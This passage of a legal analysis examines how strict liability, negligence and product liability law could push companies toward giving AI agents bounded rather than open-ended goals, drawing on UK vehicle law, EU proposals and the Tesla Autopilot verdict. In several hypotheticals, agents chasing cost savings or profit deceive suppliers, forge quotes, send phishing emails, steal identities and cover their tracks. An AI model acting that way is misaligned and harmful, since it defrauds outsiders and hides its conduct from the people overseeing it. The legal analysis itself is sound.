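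The immunity covers only criminal offences. An earlier statute, the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, deals with compensation. Its part on automated vehicles makes the insurer liable for damage that an insured vehicle causes while driving itself, so the victim doesn't have to prove that anybody was careless. Interface explains that the insurer can then seek reimbursement from whoever was ultimately at fault, such as the manufacturer. The part on automated vehicles has been in force since April 2021, according to Goudkamp.

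The 2024 Act sets a single threshold for autonomy, which a vehicle either meets or fails in given conditions. Interface describes both Acts as grading vehicles by levels of autonomy, which fits the 2024 Act only loosely. The Act therefore supports the idea that responsibility should shift when nobody is monitoring the machine, but it offers little guidance on how to divide responsibility at intermediate levels of autonomy.

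There is also little evidence yet of how the Act affects companies' behaviour. *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026), a July summary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, reports that the rules on permits for passenger services came into force in May, while the safety principles were still a draft under consultation. The secretary can't authorise any vehicle until those principles take effect.

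### Two abandoned proposals in the European Union

In October 2020 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems, which an annex to the law would list. These operators would have had to carry liability insurance, and could not have escaped liability by showing that they had taken due care or that the system had acted autonomously. Whether a system was high-risk would have depended on its autonomy, the severity and likelihood of potential harm, and how people used it. Operators of other AI systems would have been liable unless they could show that they were not at fault.

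The Parliament's definition of an operator included anybody who had some control over a system's risks and benefited from running it. A company that deployed a listed system would therefore have been strictly liable for the harm the system caused. This would have put the cost of that harm on the party that normally sets the agent's task.

The Commission proposed a milder AI Liability Directive in September 2022, which kept liability based on fault and tried to make fault easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases would have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission left strict liability and compulsory insurance for a later review. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it formally withdrew it later that year.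 Claims against deployers in the EU still depend mostly on national law, while the revised Product Liability Directive covers claims against producers.

### Unsupervised agents with closed tasks

A scale of autonomy usually measures how much people are involved in what an agent does, not whether the agent's goal has an end. The difference is clearest in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines five levels by the user's role. From the least autonomous agent to the most, the user is an operator, a collaborator, a consultant, an approver or an observer.

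Suppose the manufacturer's invoice agent works through its 400 invoices overnight with nobody intervening. The user is at most an observer, so the agent is at the highest level of autonomy. The manufacturer's supplier-cost agent looks for savings without limit, but the purchasing manager approves each contract before the agent signs it. The user is an approver, so this agent is one level lower. If liability rose with the level of autonomy, the invoice agent would face the stricter rule even though its goal is bounded.

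This order may be right. An approver who reads every contract may stop most of the harm the supplier-cost agent would otherwise do, while an unsupervised invoice agent could pay hundreds of forged invoices overnight. But approval reduces harm only if the approver reads the contracts carefully. An agent that keeps finding new savings will keep sending contracts for approval, and a busy manager may start approving them without reading them. The agent would then act almost as freely as an unsupervised one but keep its lower grade.

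Interface partly avoids the problem, since the range of an agent's tasks is one of its three criteria. But it has to combine the criteria into one number, and they can conflict. The invoice agent has a narrow task and no supervision, while the supplier-cost agent has a broad task and close supervision, so neither fits neatly on a scale where tasks get broader as supervision falls. Interface's argument for why liability should move relies mainly on human control. Its example of a safer design is an agent that needs the user's approval for financial transactions, but such an agent could still have an open-ended goal.

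Self-driving vehicles don't raise this difficulty because a car has a destination and stops when it gets there. British legislators could therefore concentrate on who was watching the road. The closest thing to a bounded task in the 2024 Act is the list of authorised locations and circumstances. A similar rule for AI agents might let an agent run unsupervised only for stated purposes, such as matching invoices below a certain value, and keep the deployer fully responsible for anything else. That would reward bounded tasks directly, but somebody would have to approve the purposes. Interface points out that AI agents have no authorisation system like the one for cars.

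*Acting with AI* proposes three categories instead of levels, based on how the person and the agent interact: pure tool use, collaborative planning and "autonomous drift". An agent that matches invoices exactly as instructed looks like a tool even if nobody is watching it, whereas one that works out with the manager how to cut costs looks like a partner in planning. These categories seem to separate the two purchasing agents better than a scale of supervision does. But the deployer of the open-ended agent wouldn't necessarily pay more, because the developer could be liable in some planning cases.

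### Moving liability away from the company that sets the task

Grading by autonomy can also give the deployer a reason to choose the open-ended goal. In the earlier invented example, a manufacturer that paid for all the harm chose the fixed task because it netted 140, while the open-ended goal would have netted 120 (180 in value minus 60 in harm).

Suppose instead that the manufacturer is fully liable for the fixed-task agent, because that agent has a low level of autonomy, but the law moves half the liability for the open-ended agent to the developer. The fixed task still nets 140, but the open-ended goal now nets 180 − 30 = 150, so the manufacturer switches to it. The manufacturer would switch whenever the law moved more than a third of the open-ended agent's liability to the developer. An equal split for both agents would only have left the manufacturer indifferent. The graded rule does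 worse because it reduces the manufacturer's share of liability only if the manufacturer chooses the more dangerous goal.

The developer could undo this by charging more for open-ended use. If it added 30 to the price of the open-ended agent, the manufacturer would again net 120 from that agent and go back to the fixed task. A flat increase for all customers wouldn't have this effect, because it would raise the price of both options equally. Charging by the amount of computing an agent uses might help a little, since an agent with no stopping point tends to run for longer, but computing is a poor measure of harm to suppliers. Charging more for open-ended use therefore works only if the developer can tell what its customers are asking their agents to do.

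Aguirre's proposal and a bill from his Future of Life Institute both put strict liability mainly on the developer's side. Aguirre would apply it to those who create, provide or host a model and exempt end users, which leaves it unclear how he would treat a company that runs an agent on somebody else's model. The bill would explicitly exempt deployers, though they could still face negligence claims. It would also void contracts that make others reimburse a frontier developer for its liability. This would protect small companies from terms they can't negotiate, but developers could then pass the cost on to deployers only through prices.

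British law treats people in self-driving cars leniently because they have little control over the driving. A deployer that stops supervising its agent also gives up control over individual actions, but it chose to do so and still decides what the agent is for. If less control always meant less liability, a company could reduce its liability by supervising less.

The British legislation limits this problem for cars. Johnson (2023), in *Insurance and the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, explains that someone who causes an accident by negligently letting a car start driving itself when it shouldn't can't claim for their own injuries. The insurer still pays everybody else. This penalty would be too weak for the deployer of an AI agent, which has the least reason to avoid other people's losses.

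Interface recognises that users may deploy very autonomous agents carelessly because they expect to be "off the hook". To prevent this, it would require users to take care in choosing and overseeing an agent, even at level 5. A supplier harmed by the manufacturer's cost-cutting agent could then argue that the manufacturer was careless to give the agent so much freedom.

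## The case for negligence: giving an agent too much freedom as a lack of care

The case for strict liability rested on the assumption that courts consider how carefully a manufacturer ran its supplier-cost agent, but not whether the agent needed such a broad goal. If courts do consider that, choosing too broad a goal can itself be negligent, and the manufacturer would have to pay for the resulting harm even without strict liability.

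### The Hand formula

The best-known test of reasonable care in American law comes from Judge Learned Hand, who set it out in 1947 in a case about a barge that broke loose from its pier. As Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, puts it, liability arises only when preventing the harm would have cost less than the harm was expected to cost. In symbols, it is careless to omit a precaution if

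*B < P · L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it, and *L* is the size of the loss. Many precautions make harm less likely without ruling it out. For these, the right-hand side is the reduction in expected harm.

Suppose an open-ended agent has a 3% chance each year of wronging a supplier at a cost to the supplier of $2 million, and a fixed task would lower this chance to 1%. Expected harm would fall from $60,000 to $20,000 a year, as in the earlier invented example. The fixed task in that example was also worth $20,000 a year less to the manufacturer, so narrowing the goal costs $20,000 and prevents $40,000 of expected harm. A manufacturer that leaves the goal open-ended is therefore negligent under Hand's test.

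If the manufacturer chooses the fixed task, it has taken due care and keeps $160,000. If it chooses the open-ended goal, it receives $180,000 but owes an average of $40,000 in damages for the harm that a fixed task would have prevented. That leaves an average of $140,000, so it prefers the fixed task. As under strict liability, it prefers the open-ended goal if it expects to pay less than half of the damages it owes.

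Negligence can also take account of benefits to the public, which Ramakrishnan considers one of its main advantages over strict liability. In the earlier example, some open-ended agents brought outsiders a benefit of 30. Narrowing such an agent's goal would cost society 50 and prevent only 40 of harm, so leaving it open isn't careless. A manufacturer whose agent has no public benefit would still have to narrow its goal. But to judge both manufacturers correctly, a court has to know how much harm each goal does and what it is worth to the company that chose it and to everybody else.

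Hand's test favours bounded goals less if the manufacturer can have its purchasing manager approve every contract. In the earlier example, approval reduced the value of the open-ended agent from 180 to 170 and the harm from 60 to 25. Approval loses 10 in value but prevents 35 in harm, so a manufacturer that omits it is careless. Replacing the open-ended goal with the fixed task would then lose another 10 in value but prevent only another 5 in harm. A manufacturer that requires this approval has therefore taken due care and can keep the open-ended goal.

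### Whether courts will question the goal

Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, doubts that courts would ask such questions. When an SUV driver runs over a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the advantages of an SUV over a lighter car justified the extra danger to other people. Weil expects courts to ask whether AI companies followed well-established safety practices, but not whether it was reasonable to build a system with certain broad features. By the same reasoning, a court might not ask whether a company should have given its agent an open-ended goal.

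Ramakrishnan accepts that courts judge how carefully people drive, not how much they drive. He gives the example of a truck driver who takes a much longer route to the grocery store because it is prettier, and so puts more pedestrians at risk. Few judges, if any, would let a jury hold the driver liable for that choice. But he denies that negligence law is limited to precautions within an activity. He cites Gilles's *Rule-Based Negligence and the Regulation of Activity Levels* (1992) to argue that many risky decisions can count either as too much of an activity or as too little care. A developer that releases a model despite a substantial remaining risk could be described as releasing too many models or as being careless in how it develops and releases them. Ramakrishnan finds the second description more natural.

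His dispute with Weil is about developers, but the argument seems stronger for deployers. Arguing that a developer should not have released its model is close to arguing that it should have stayed out of the business. A supplier suing a manufacturer can argue more modestly that the manufacturer should have kept using its agent but given it a narrower instruction. That sounds like an ordinary precaution, and the supplier can identify it and estimate its cost.

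Ramakrishnan also argues that courts can find it negligent to carry on an activity at all. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court described a drug company's duty as a continuum from printing a warning to taking the drug off the market. A company breaches this duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a cricket ball hit a woman in the road outside the ground. Lord Reid remarked that if people can't play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they shouldn't play there.

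The two cases give a harmed supplier less help than this suggests, because they show that a court may condemn an activity but not that courts often do. An agent that usually behaves well and saves its owner money is easier to defend than a drug that nobody should take. The cricket club won its case because the chance of a ball hitting somebody in the road was so small. Both courts considered whether to do something at all, whereas the choice between a fixed task and an open-ended goal is a matter of degree, like the choice between a lighter car and an SUV. Ramakrishnan himself notes that judges sometimes dismiss claims against an activity before a jury hears them, because they doubt their own competence or defer to social norms or to other branches of government.

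AI companies' legal defences are probably better evidence for Ramakrishnan's view. In the cases he found, every developer answered claims about its model's dangerous behaviour by arguing that it had taken reasonable precautions. None argued that nobody could have predicted or prevented the behaviour. In a suit over the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager whom its chatbot had allegedly encouraged, OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly and built in safeguards. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer that said it had no way to reduce the risk would invite punitive damages, because it would be admitting that it released the model anyway. He also points out that California's standard jury instruction has jurors consider what a reasonably careful person would have done and doesn't mention activity levels.

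Courts have not yet tested these defences much. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), another suit over harm from a chatbot, a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss it, but by January 2026 the companies had agreed to settle. A jury may also be more willing to blame a company for a child's death than for a supplier's lost contract.

### Purely financial losses

A supplier that sues for negligence must also show that the manufacturer owed it a duty of care. Ramakrishnan describes a hypothetical case close to the supplier-cost agent, in which a user tells an agent to keep an online business profitable and the agent defrauds a stranger to do so. Even if the developer was careless, the stranger can't recover from the developer under existing negligence law, because there is no general duty to avoid causing purely financial loss. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants carelessly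 audited a company, and a lender relied on their report and lost money. The lender couldn't recover for negligence because it had no contract or other special relationship with the accountants.

Ramakrishnan calls such gaps "remedial black holes". A general duty to prevent financial loss would close them, but he thinks it would be far too broad. He instead proposes a duty on developers to take care not to release agents that do things that would be intentional torts or crimes if a human did them. More limited duties might apply to other companies in the supply chain. He finds some support in *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court allowed a claim against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded an outsider. The loss was purely financial, but the bank knew or should have known from the employee's past behaviour that he might commit fraud.

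Ramakrishnan uses the case as an analogy for developers, but the bank seems at least as similar to a deployer, since it put someone to work and supervised him badly. If the manufacturer knew that its agent had lied in earlier negotiations, a supplier could argue that the manufacturer should have narrowed the agent's task or watched it more closely. Even if the agent had never lied before, the manufacturer might have had some warning, because researchers have already observed frontier models deceiving people in tests.

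A duty of this kind would cover fraud and similar wrongs, but not everything an open-ended agent might do to a supplier. A human purchasing manager would not be liable for bargaining hard, or for moving an order to a cheaper factory when the contract allows it. A supplier that loses money because an agent did the same would have no claim under this duty.

### Malfunctions as evidence of carelessness

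A claimant normally has to produce some evidence of what the defendant did wrong before a jury can find in the claimant's favour. In a case about an AI model, this may mean hiring experts to interpret the developer's testing records. Ramakrishnan points out that many independent experts used to work for the leading developers and may still own shares in them, or need their cooperation to get access to their models. He thinks victims of the most serious misbehaviour could usually find the evidence eventually. But the expense and uncertainty reduce what they can expect from a settlement, and may stop them from suing.

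He would therefore let claimants reach the jury by showing that the model malfunctioned, without further proof of carelessness. A malfunction could mean conduct that would be seriously unlawful and harmful if a human did it, such as a crime or an intentional tort. It could also mean conduct that violates users' or other people's clear expectations of safety. The jury could then infer that the developer was careless, but it wouldn't have to. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved it had taken reasonable care.

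American courts already allow a similar inference under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). The older version requires the defendant to have had exclusive control of the cause of the injury, and Ramakrishnan thinks this would do little to identify careless developers. He prefers the newer version, which applies when accidents of this type ordinarily happen because people in the defendant's position are negligent. Many states also have a malfunction doctrine in product liability, but it wouldn't cover agents that a developer never sold, such as those it runs internally.

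Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped to design, uses a similar test but is stricter on developers. In his example, a user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and covers its tracks, so that even a careful user would neither prevent nor notice it. Under the bill, the victims would have to show that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that had adapted the model intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it. The developer would then be liable however careful it had been, whereas under Ramakrishnan's proposal it could still win by persuading the jury that it had taken reasonable care.

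Ramakrishnan sees a benefit in making claimants prove carelessness. They will investigate how a company weighed the risks and publicise what they find, and some studies suggest that harm to a company's reputation deters it more than paying damages does. A malfunction doctrine would somewhat weaken claimants' incentive to investigate. He accepts this drawback, partly because the prospect of punitive damages still gives them a reason to do so.

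The doctrine would encourage bounded goals less than it might seem. If the supplier-cost agent forges a quote from a rival supplier, the forgery is much stronger evidence of carelessness by the developer than by the manufacturer, which only told the agent to cut costs. The doctrine would apply in the same way to an invoice agent that forged a receipt. Open-ended agents may have more opportunities for fraud, so developers might face more claims over them, but this would affect the manufacturer only through developers' prices or restrictions.

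### Users who know the risks

Several scholars agree with Ramakrishnan that existing law is mostly adequate. *Rethinking Robot Liability* argues that negligence and product liability are flexible doctrines with a long history of dealing with new technologies. Herbosch gives product liability a larger role than Ramakrishnan does, at least for developers. Developers choose the training data, design and safeguards, so they can usually prevent harm most cheaply, and they can spread the cost through their prices. He sees negligence as essential mainly for governing users.

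Herbosch thinks a doctor who relies on a diagnostic tool and knows its error rate should bear some of the responsibility for its mistakes. The user's share should depend on how well they can judge the risks of deploying the system. This suggests that a manufacturer with an experienced technology department should bear more than a member of the public who asks a chatbot for advice. Developers should warn users about their systems' limits. If a developer warned that its purchasing agent sometimes deceives suppliers when given a broad target, a manufacturer using the agent could hardly claim it had no reason to choose a narrower task. The warning would shift more of the cost to the company that sets the goal. But Herbosch concedes that the risks of complex systems are hard to convey in a warning.

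His other main adjustment concerns causation. Even if the manufacturer was careless to leave the goal open-ended, the agent might also have wronged the supplier under a fixed task. Courts have faced the same problem in medical malpractice, where a patient might have died even with proper treatment. One solution is to award damages for the *loss of a chance*, calculated by multiplying the full loss by the probability that the carelessness caused it.

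In the example, the chance of a wrong was 3% with the open-ended goal and 1% with the fixed task. If a wrong happens under the open-ended goal, the probability that the fixed task would have prevented it is therefore two thirds. Under the usual rule, the supplier would recover its full $2 million because this probability is more than one half. If the fixed task had lowered the chance only to 2%, the probability would be one third and the supplier would recover nothing. Damages for loss of a chance would be about $1.33 million in the first case and $667,000 in the second, so on average the manufacturer would pay for exactly the harm that its choice of goal added. But a court would need good estimates of the chance of a wrong under both the goal and the task, and it's unlikely to have them when a technology is new.

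### Blaming the agent

A company could try to avoid these questions by arguing that the agent, not the company, caused the harm. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), where a chatbot had invented a refund policy, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. The passenger could recover a purely financial loss because he was the airline's customer.

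Higher courts have taken a similar approach to simpler software. Solicitors Journal describes *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), in which a system failure caused trading programs to make deals at about 250 times the market rate. To judge whether there had been a mistake, a majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal looked to the programmer's state of mind when he wrote the program. But that program followed fixed rules, so the case doesn't settle what a court should do when an agent chooses its own steps.

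According to Ramakrishnan, a 2025 California law, AB 316, prohibits defendants from relying on an AI system's autonomy as a defence to civil liability. Losing that defence doesn't make a defendant negligent, so a supplier that sued the manufacturer in California would still have to prove that the manufacturer had been careless.

In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and judges that clarifies how English law applies to new technology, published a non-binding statement on AI harms. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports its conclusion that English law can largely deal with such harms without a special liability regime. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports its view that businesses can't avoid responsibility for false information just because a chatbot produced it, and that developers of general-purpose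 models won't usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harm. If English courts follow the statement, victims of such harm will have to seek compensation mainly from the deployer. An employer's liability for its employees' wrongs can also cover their careless use of AI, as Solicitors Journal explains. A manufacturer might therefore have to pay if its purchasing manager carelessly gave an agent too broad a goal.

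*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published in May, considers the harder question of who bears the loss if an agent departs from its instructions despite the safeguards. AI agents aren't legal persons and can't be held to account themselves. The paper reaches no firm conclusion. Under ordinary negligence law, the victim bears the loss if the safeguards were reasonable and it was reasonable to use the agent for that purpose. Whether that use was reasonable may depend on what other companies do.

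### Common practice and published standards

Courts treat industry custom as evidence of reasonable care. If most manufacturers gave their purchasing agents open-ended goals, a manufacturer that did the same would look careful. But custom isn't conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Hand held the owner of two tugs responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather forecasts, although most tug companies didn't supply them. A supplier could similarly argue that all manufacturers were careless with their agents, but it would need good evidence that narrower goals were safer and cheap enough.

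Ramakrishnan thinks social norms excuse the truck driver's scenic route but not the release of a potentially dangerous AI system. That may be true of the most powerful models, but norms about office software could change quickly. He gives a medical example of how the comparison can become circular. If most competent doctors use the same diagnostic model, and courts judge that model by the error rate of competent doctors, it will always meet the standard. Similarly, if nearly every manufacturer uses an open-ended purchasing agent, the harm these agents usually do may come to seem like an ordinary risk of buying parts.

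Professional custom can even make it risky to hold back on using AI. According to Legal IT Insider, the taskforce's statement says professionals may be liable for failing to use AI when a competent member of their profession would have used it. This doesn't require them to give AI open-ended goals, but a purchasing consultant who used it only to check invoices while competitors' agents were finding large savings might worry about a claim from a client.

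Published standards can have the opposite effect, because a claimant can cite them as evidence of what careful companies do. Examples include AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, and the "rule of two" on combining permissions. Ramakrishnan notes that under negligence, but not under strict liability, a company's chief lawyer can tell its managers that following best practice offers some protection against a ruinous judgment. A widely accepted standard requiring every agent to have a defined scope and a stopping point would therefore give lawyers a reason to insist on both.

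The rule of two doesn't do this, because it doesn't restrict the agent's goal. Weil expects courts to ask only whether a company followed well-established safety practices. If they do, they would probably find that a manufacturer that followed the rule took reasonable care, even if it told its agent to "reduce our supplier costs".

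## Product liability: whether an open-ended goal is a design defect

A negligence claim over the supplier-cost agent would mostly concern how the manufacturer ran it. A product liability claim is against the company that sold the agent and concerns how that company designed it. If courts found an agent defective because its goal has no limits, developers would have a reason to build limits in, and some deployers would get bounded agents without choosing them.

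Product liability also covers faults in manufacture and warnings, but Herbosch expects most claims about harmful AI outputs to be about design, because the outputs usually come from training rather than a faulty part. In *Liability for AI Agents* he proposes treating poor training data as a manufacturing defect, which would make the developer strictly liable. This wouldn't help much with open-ended goals, since an agent with excellent training data can still do harm by pursuing the goal somebody gave it.

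Product liability generally covers injury to people and damage to property, so a supplier that only loses a contract can't use it. Suppose instead that the supplier-cost agent can schedule deliveries. It keeps shortening the unloading slots to reduce what the manufacturer pays for waiting time. In the rush, a forklift injures a supplier's driver, who sues the developer.

### Two tests for a defective design

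Florida courts apply either or both of two tests for design defects, according to the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025). Under the *consumer expectations* test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. Under the *risk-utility* test, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the product's foreseeable risks, and that not using it made the product "not reasonably safe".

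The risk-utility wording comes from section 2(b) of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). Many states, but not all, now require claimants to identify an alternative design. Ramakrishnan quotes California's standard jury instruction, under which the claimant must prove only that the design was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The seller then loses unless it proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A safer alternative is one of several things for the jury to consider.

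The consumer expectations test would not help the driver much, because the consumer here is the manufacturer, which expected the agent to find savings and got them. Courts let bystanders bring product liability claims, but Ramakrishnan points out that they sometimes still judge safety by what the buyer would expect. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), a federal appeals court rejected a claim over fertiliser that a criminal had turned into a weapon, because the claimant couldn't show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. The risk-utility test would therefore suit the driver better.

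### A bounded agent as the alternative design

The driver first has to identify a design choice that the developer made. The manufacturer wrote the instruction "reduce our supplier costs", but the developer built software that accepts instructions without a stopping point, and could have made the software require one.

Ramakrishnan thinks the idea of a design is a poor fit for some claims about AI. Developers discover a model's internal settings through automated trial and error, so a claim that they tested the model too little is about their procedures rather than the model's design. He accepts that a model's standing instructions can count as part of its design. A required stopping point would be in those instructions or in the ordinary software around the model, so it should also count as part of the design.

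Feasibility also looks easy to prove. The same agent can already reconcile 400 invoices and stop, so the developer doesn't have to invent anything. In the earlier hypothetical, replacing the open-ended goal with a fixed task cost the manufacturer $20,000 a year and prevented $40,000 a year in harm. If a jury accepted figures like these, it could well find that leaving out the limit made the agent unreasonably dangerous.

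But a developer sells one design to many customers. Suppose it has ten. For seven of them, a stopping point costs 20 and prevents 40 in harm, as it does for the manufacturer. The other three use the agent to search for new materials, and for each of them it prevents the same 40 but costs 100. Including a stopping point for all ten would cost 440 and prevent only 400, so the developer could argue that its design was reasonable without one. The driver should therefore propose a stopping point that is on by default but that customers can remove. If only the three materials researchers remove it, it costs 140 and prevents 280.

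The driver's lawyer might not propose a bounded goal. In the earlier example, having a manager approve every contract cost half as much as the fixed task and prevented nearly as much harm, so it would be easier to defend in court. The lawyer could also suggest a fixed minimum time for unloading a truck, which would cost even less and relate directly to the accident. The driver needs only one good alternative, and it will probably be the cheapest one that would have prevented this injury. A series of successful claims might therefore lead developers to add many specific safeguards to their agents without giving them a stopping point.

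### A safer version or a different product

The developer's best reply is that a bounded agent is a different product, not a safer version of the one the customer bought. The customer wanted an agent that would find savings nobody had thought of, and an agent that checks a list and stops doesn't do that.

Courts have accepted similar arguments. In *Dreisonstok v. Volkswagenwerk* (1974), a federal appeals court refused to judge a Volkswagen van against an ordinary car that would have protected people in the front seats better. Buyers chose the van for its interior space, which was also why its front seats were so close to the front of the vehicle. In *Caterpillar v. Shears* (1995), the Supreme Court of Texas rejected a claim over a loader whose owner could remove its protective cage. The court noted that a motorcycle would be safer with two more wheels and a cab, but would no longer be a motorcycle.

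Whether a product has a reasonable alternative design can depend on how the product is defined. An official comment on section 2(b) gives the example of a toy gun that fires hard pellets. A gun that fires ping-pong balls is a reasonable alternative if the product is defined as a toy gun, but there may be no alternative if it is defined as a realistic toy gun, because customers value the same feature that injures people. Similarly, the driver will say that the product is a purchasing agent, and the developer will say that it is an agent for finding unlimited savings.

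This defence is strong against a proposal to replace "reduce our supplier costs" with "reconcile these 400 invoices", but it seems much weaker against "reduce our supplier costs by 5% this year, then stop and report". That agent runs on the same model and software and still looks for savings nobody had thought of, but it can't keep squeezing the unloading slots after it has reached its target. The driver would still need evidence, normally from an expert, that a target makes such injuries substantially less likely, because an agent that finds the first 4% easily may do its worst damage while looking for the last 1%.

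If the court agrees that a bounded agent is a different product, the driver could argue that nobody should sell the open-ended kind at all. The best-known case supporting this argument is *O'Brien v. Muskin* (1983), in which a man dived into a shallow above-ground swimming pool and his hands slid apart on the vinyl lining. The Supreme Court of New Jersey held that a jury could find the pool defective if its risks outweighed its usefulness, even if no better lining material existed. Four years later the state legislature largely reversed this rule. New Jersey now generally excuses a seller if no practical alternative existed, with a narrow exception for extremely dangerous products that have little or no use.

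The 1998 *Restatement* takes a similar position. It leaves open the possibility that a few products are so dangerous and so useless that a claimant doesn't have to show an alternative design, but it doesn't include alcohol, guns or above-ground pools among them. An agent that saves companies money is obviously useful, so a court is very unlikely to find open-ended agents defective as a category.

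### Limits that the buyer switches off

If developers ship agents with a removable stopping point, some customers will remove it. *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999) suggests who would then be responsible. A New York school bus company bought buses without the reversing alarm that the seller offered as an optional extra. The company knew about the alarm but didn't want the noise because its parking yard was near houses, and it told drivers to use the horn instead. A bus reversing in the yard hit one of the company's drivers, who sued the seller.

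New York's highest court ruled for the seller. It held that a product without an optional safety device isn't defective if three conditions hold:

- The buyer knows the product and its uses thoroughly, and knows that the device is available.
- There are normal uses in which the product is not unreasonably dangerous without the device.
- The buyer is in a position to weigh the benefits and risks of doing without it, given how it will use the product.

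If a manufacturer with an experienced technology department switches off its agent's stopping point, it probably meets all three. A small shop that clicks through a settings page may not meet the first. The developer would also be in a weaker position if it hid the stopping point in a menu or encouraged customers to remove it.

The reasoning is less convincing when the danger is to outsiders. A bus company has several reasons to care about its own drivers, but the manufacturer has less reason to care about a supplier's driver, except to the extent that it expects to pay for his injuries. In the example with ten customers, each of the seven ordinary customers gains 20 by removing the stopping point and will do so unless it expects to bear at least half of the extra harm. An optional limit therefore protects the developer from liability but produces bounded agents only if something else, such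 as negligence law, makes the deployer pay for the harm.

A manager's decision to turn off the agent's narrower goal could make a negligence claim easier, though. The driver would no longer have to persuade a court that the manufacturer should have thought of such a goal, because the agent came with one.

### Tesla's Autopilot and the roads it was meant for

The closest precedent for a claim of this kind arose from a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He had pressed the accelerator and was going 62 miles per hour, although Autopilot's own limit on that type of road was 45. While he was reaching down for his dropped phone, the car went through a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo.

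Every driving system has an *operational design domain*, the conditions its makers designed it for. According to the court's order in *Benavides v. Tesla*, the owner's manual said Autopilot's steering function was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let drivers turn it on elsewhere, including the two-lane road where McGee crashed. The claimants argued that Tesla should have confined the function to suitable roads by *geofencing*, which uses the car's location to decide whether the system can run. General Motors already did this with its system, and federal accident investigators had recommended such limits to Tesla and other carmakers in 2017.

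Tesla replied that industry guidance left drivers to decide when and where to use this type of system. It argued that the claimants were calling Autopilot defective because it didn't stop drivers from being irresponsible. In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom still let the design claim go to a jury. She found enough evidence that letting people use Autopilot outside its domain without training was unreasonably dangerous, because they would be more likely to rely on it where Tesla knew it would probably fail. She dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation (Fortune, 2025).

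Causation was the claimants' hardest problem. Their experts conceded that geofencing wouldn't have stopped McGee from pressing the accelerator, and that he might have reached for his phone in any car. The judge held that the claimants could get to trial without ruling this out with certainty, because a jury could infer that McGee would have paid more attention without Autopilot. The supplier's driver would have a similar problem, since an agent with a 5% target might have shortened the unloading slots too.

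In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists the damages against Tesla as $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. In July the attorneys general of those three states filed a brief asking the court to reverse the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

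In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed the same day, business groups and an association of insurers argue that geofencing wasn't standard in 2019, and that Florida law judges a product by what was possible when the company made it. They also object that Tesla could have reduced its liability by leaving Autopilot out, because the claimants said only that a car with Autopilot needs geofencing, not that every car does. The groups call this an "innovation tax" that will keep life-saving features off the market. Somebody who wants companies to prefer bounded agents may welcome a deterrent to autonomy, but would have to accept that it also discourages autonomous features that make people safer.

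Even if the judgment survives, it won't establish that a missing limit on use is by itself a defect. The claimants also complained that Tesla's warnings were inadequate, that the car monitored its driver poorly and that it didn't brake for the parked Chevrolet. Tesla (2025) asked for a new trial if the evidence was too weak on any one of the theories that went to the jury.

The case does help the supplier's driver in some ways. He too is a bystander, and Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes a bystander's claim as new in litigation of this kind. The court also treated a limit on where a system runs as part of its design, and didn't accept that the user's carelessness automatically excused the seller. A developer whose documentation recommends the agent only for tasks with a clear end, but whose software accepts any instruction, would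 be in much the same position as Tesla with its manual. This gives developers a reason to enforce the limits they recommend, though they could also respond by no longer recommending limits.

But a geofence restricts where a system can operate, so it is more like a permission than a goal, and nobody complained that Autopilot's goal was open-ended. The nearest equivalent for the supplier-cost agent would be a block on changing delivery schedules. *Benavides* therefore supports claims about permissions more directly than claims about goals. McGee also used Autopilot where its manual told him not to, whereas a manufacturer isn't misusing an agent by giving it an open-ended goal if the agent was advertised for that purpose.

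### Whether an agent is a product

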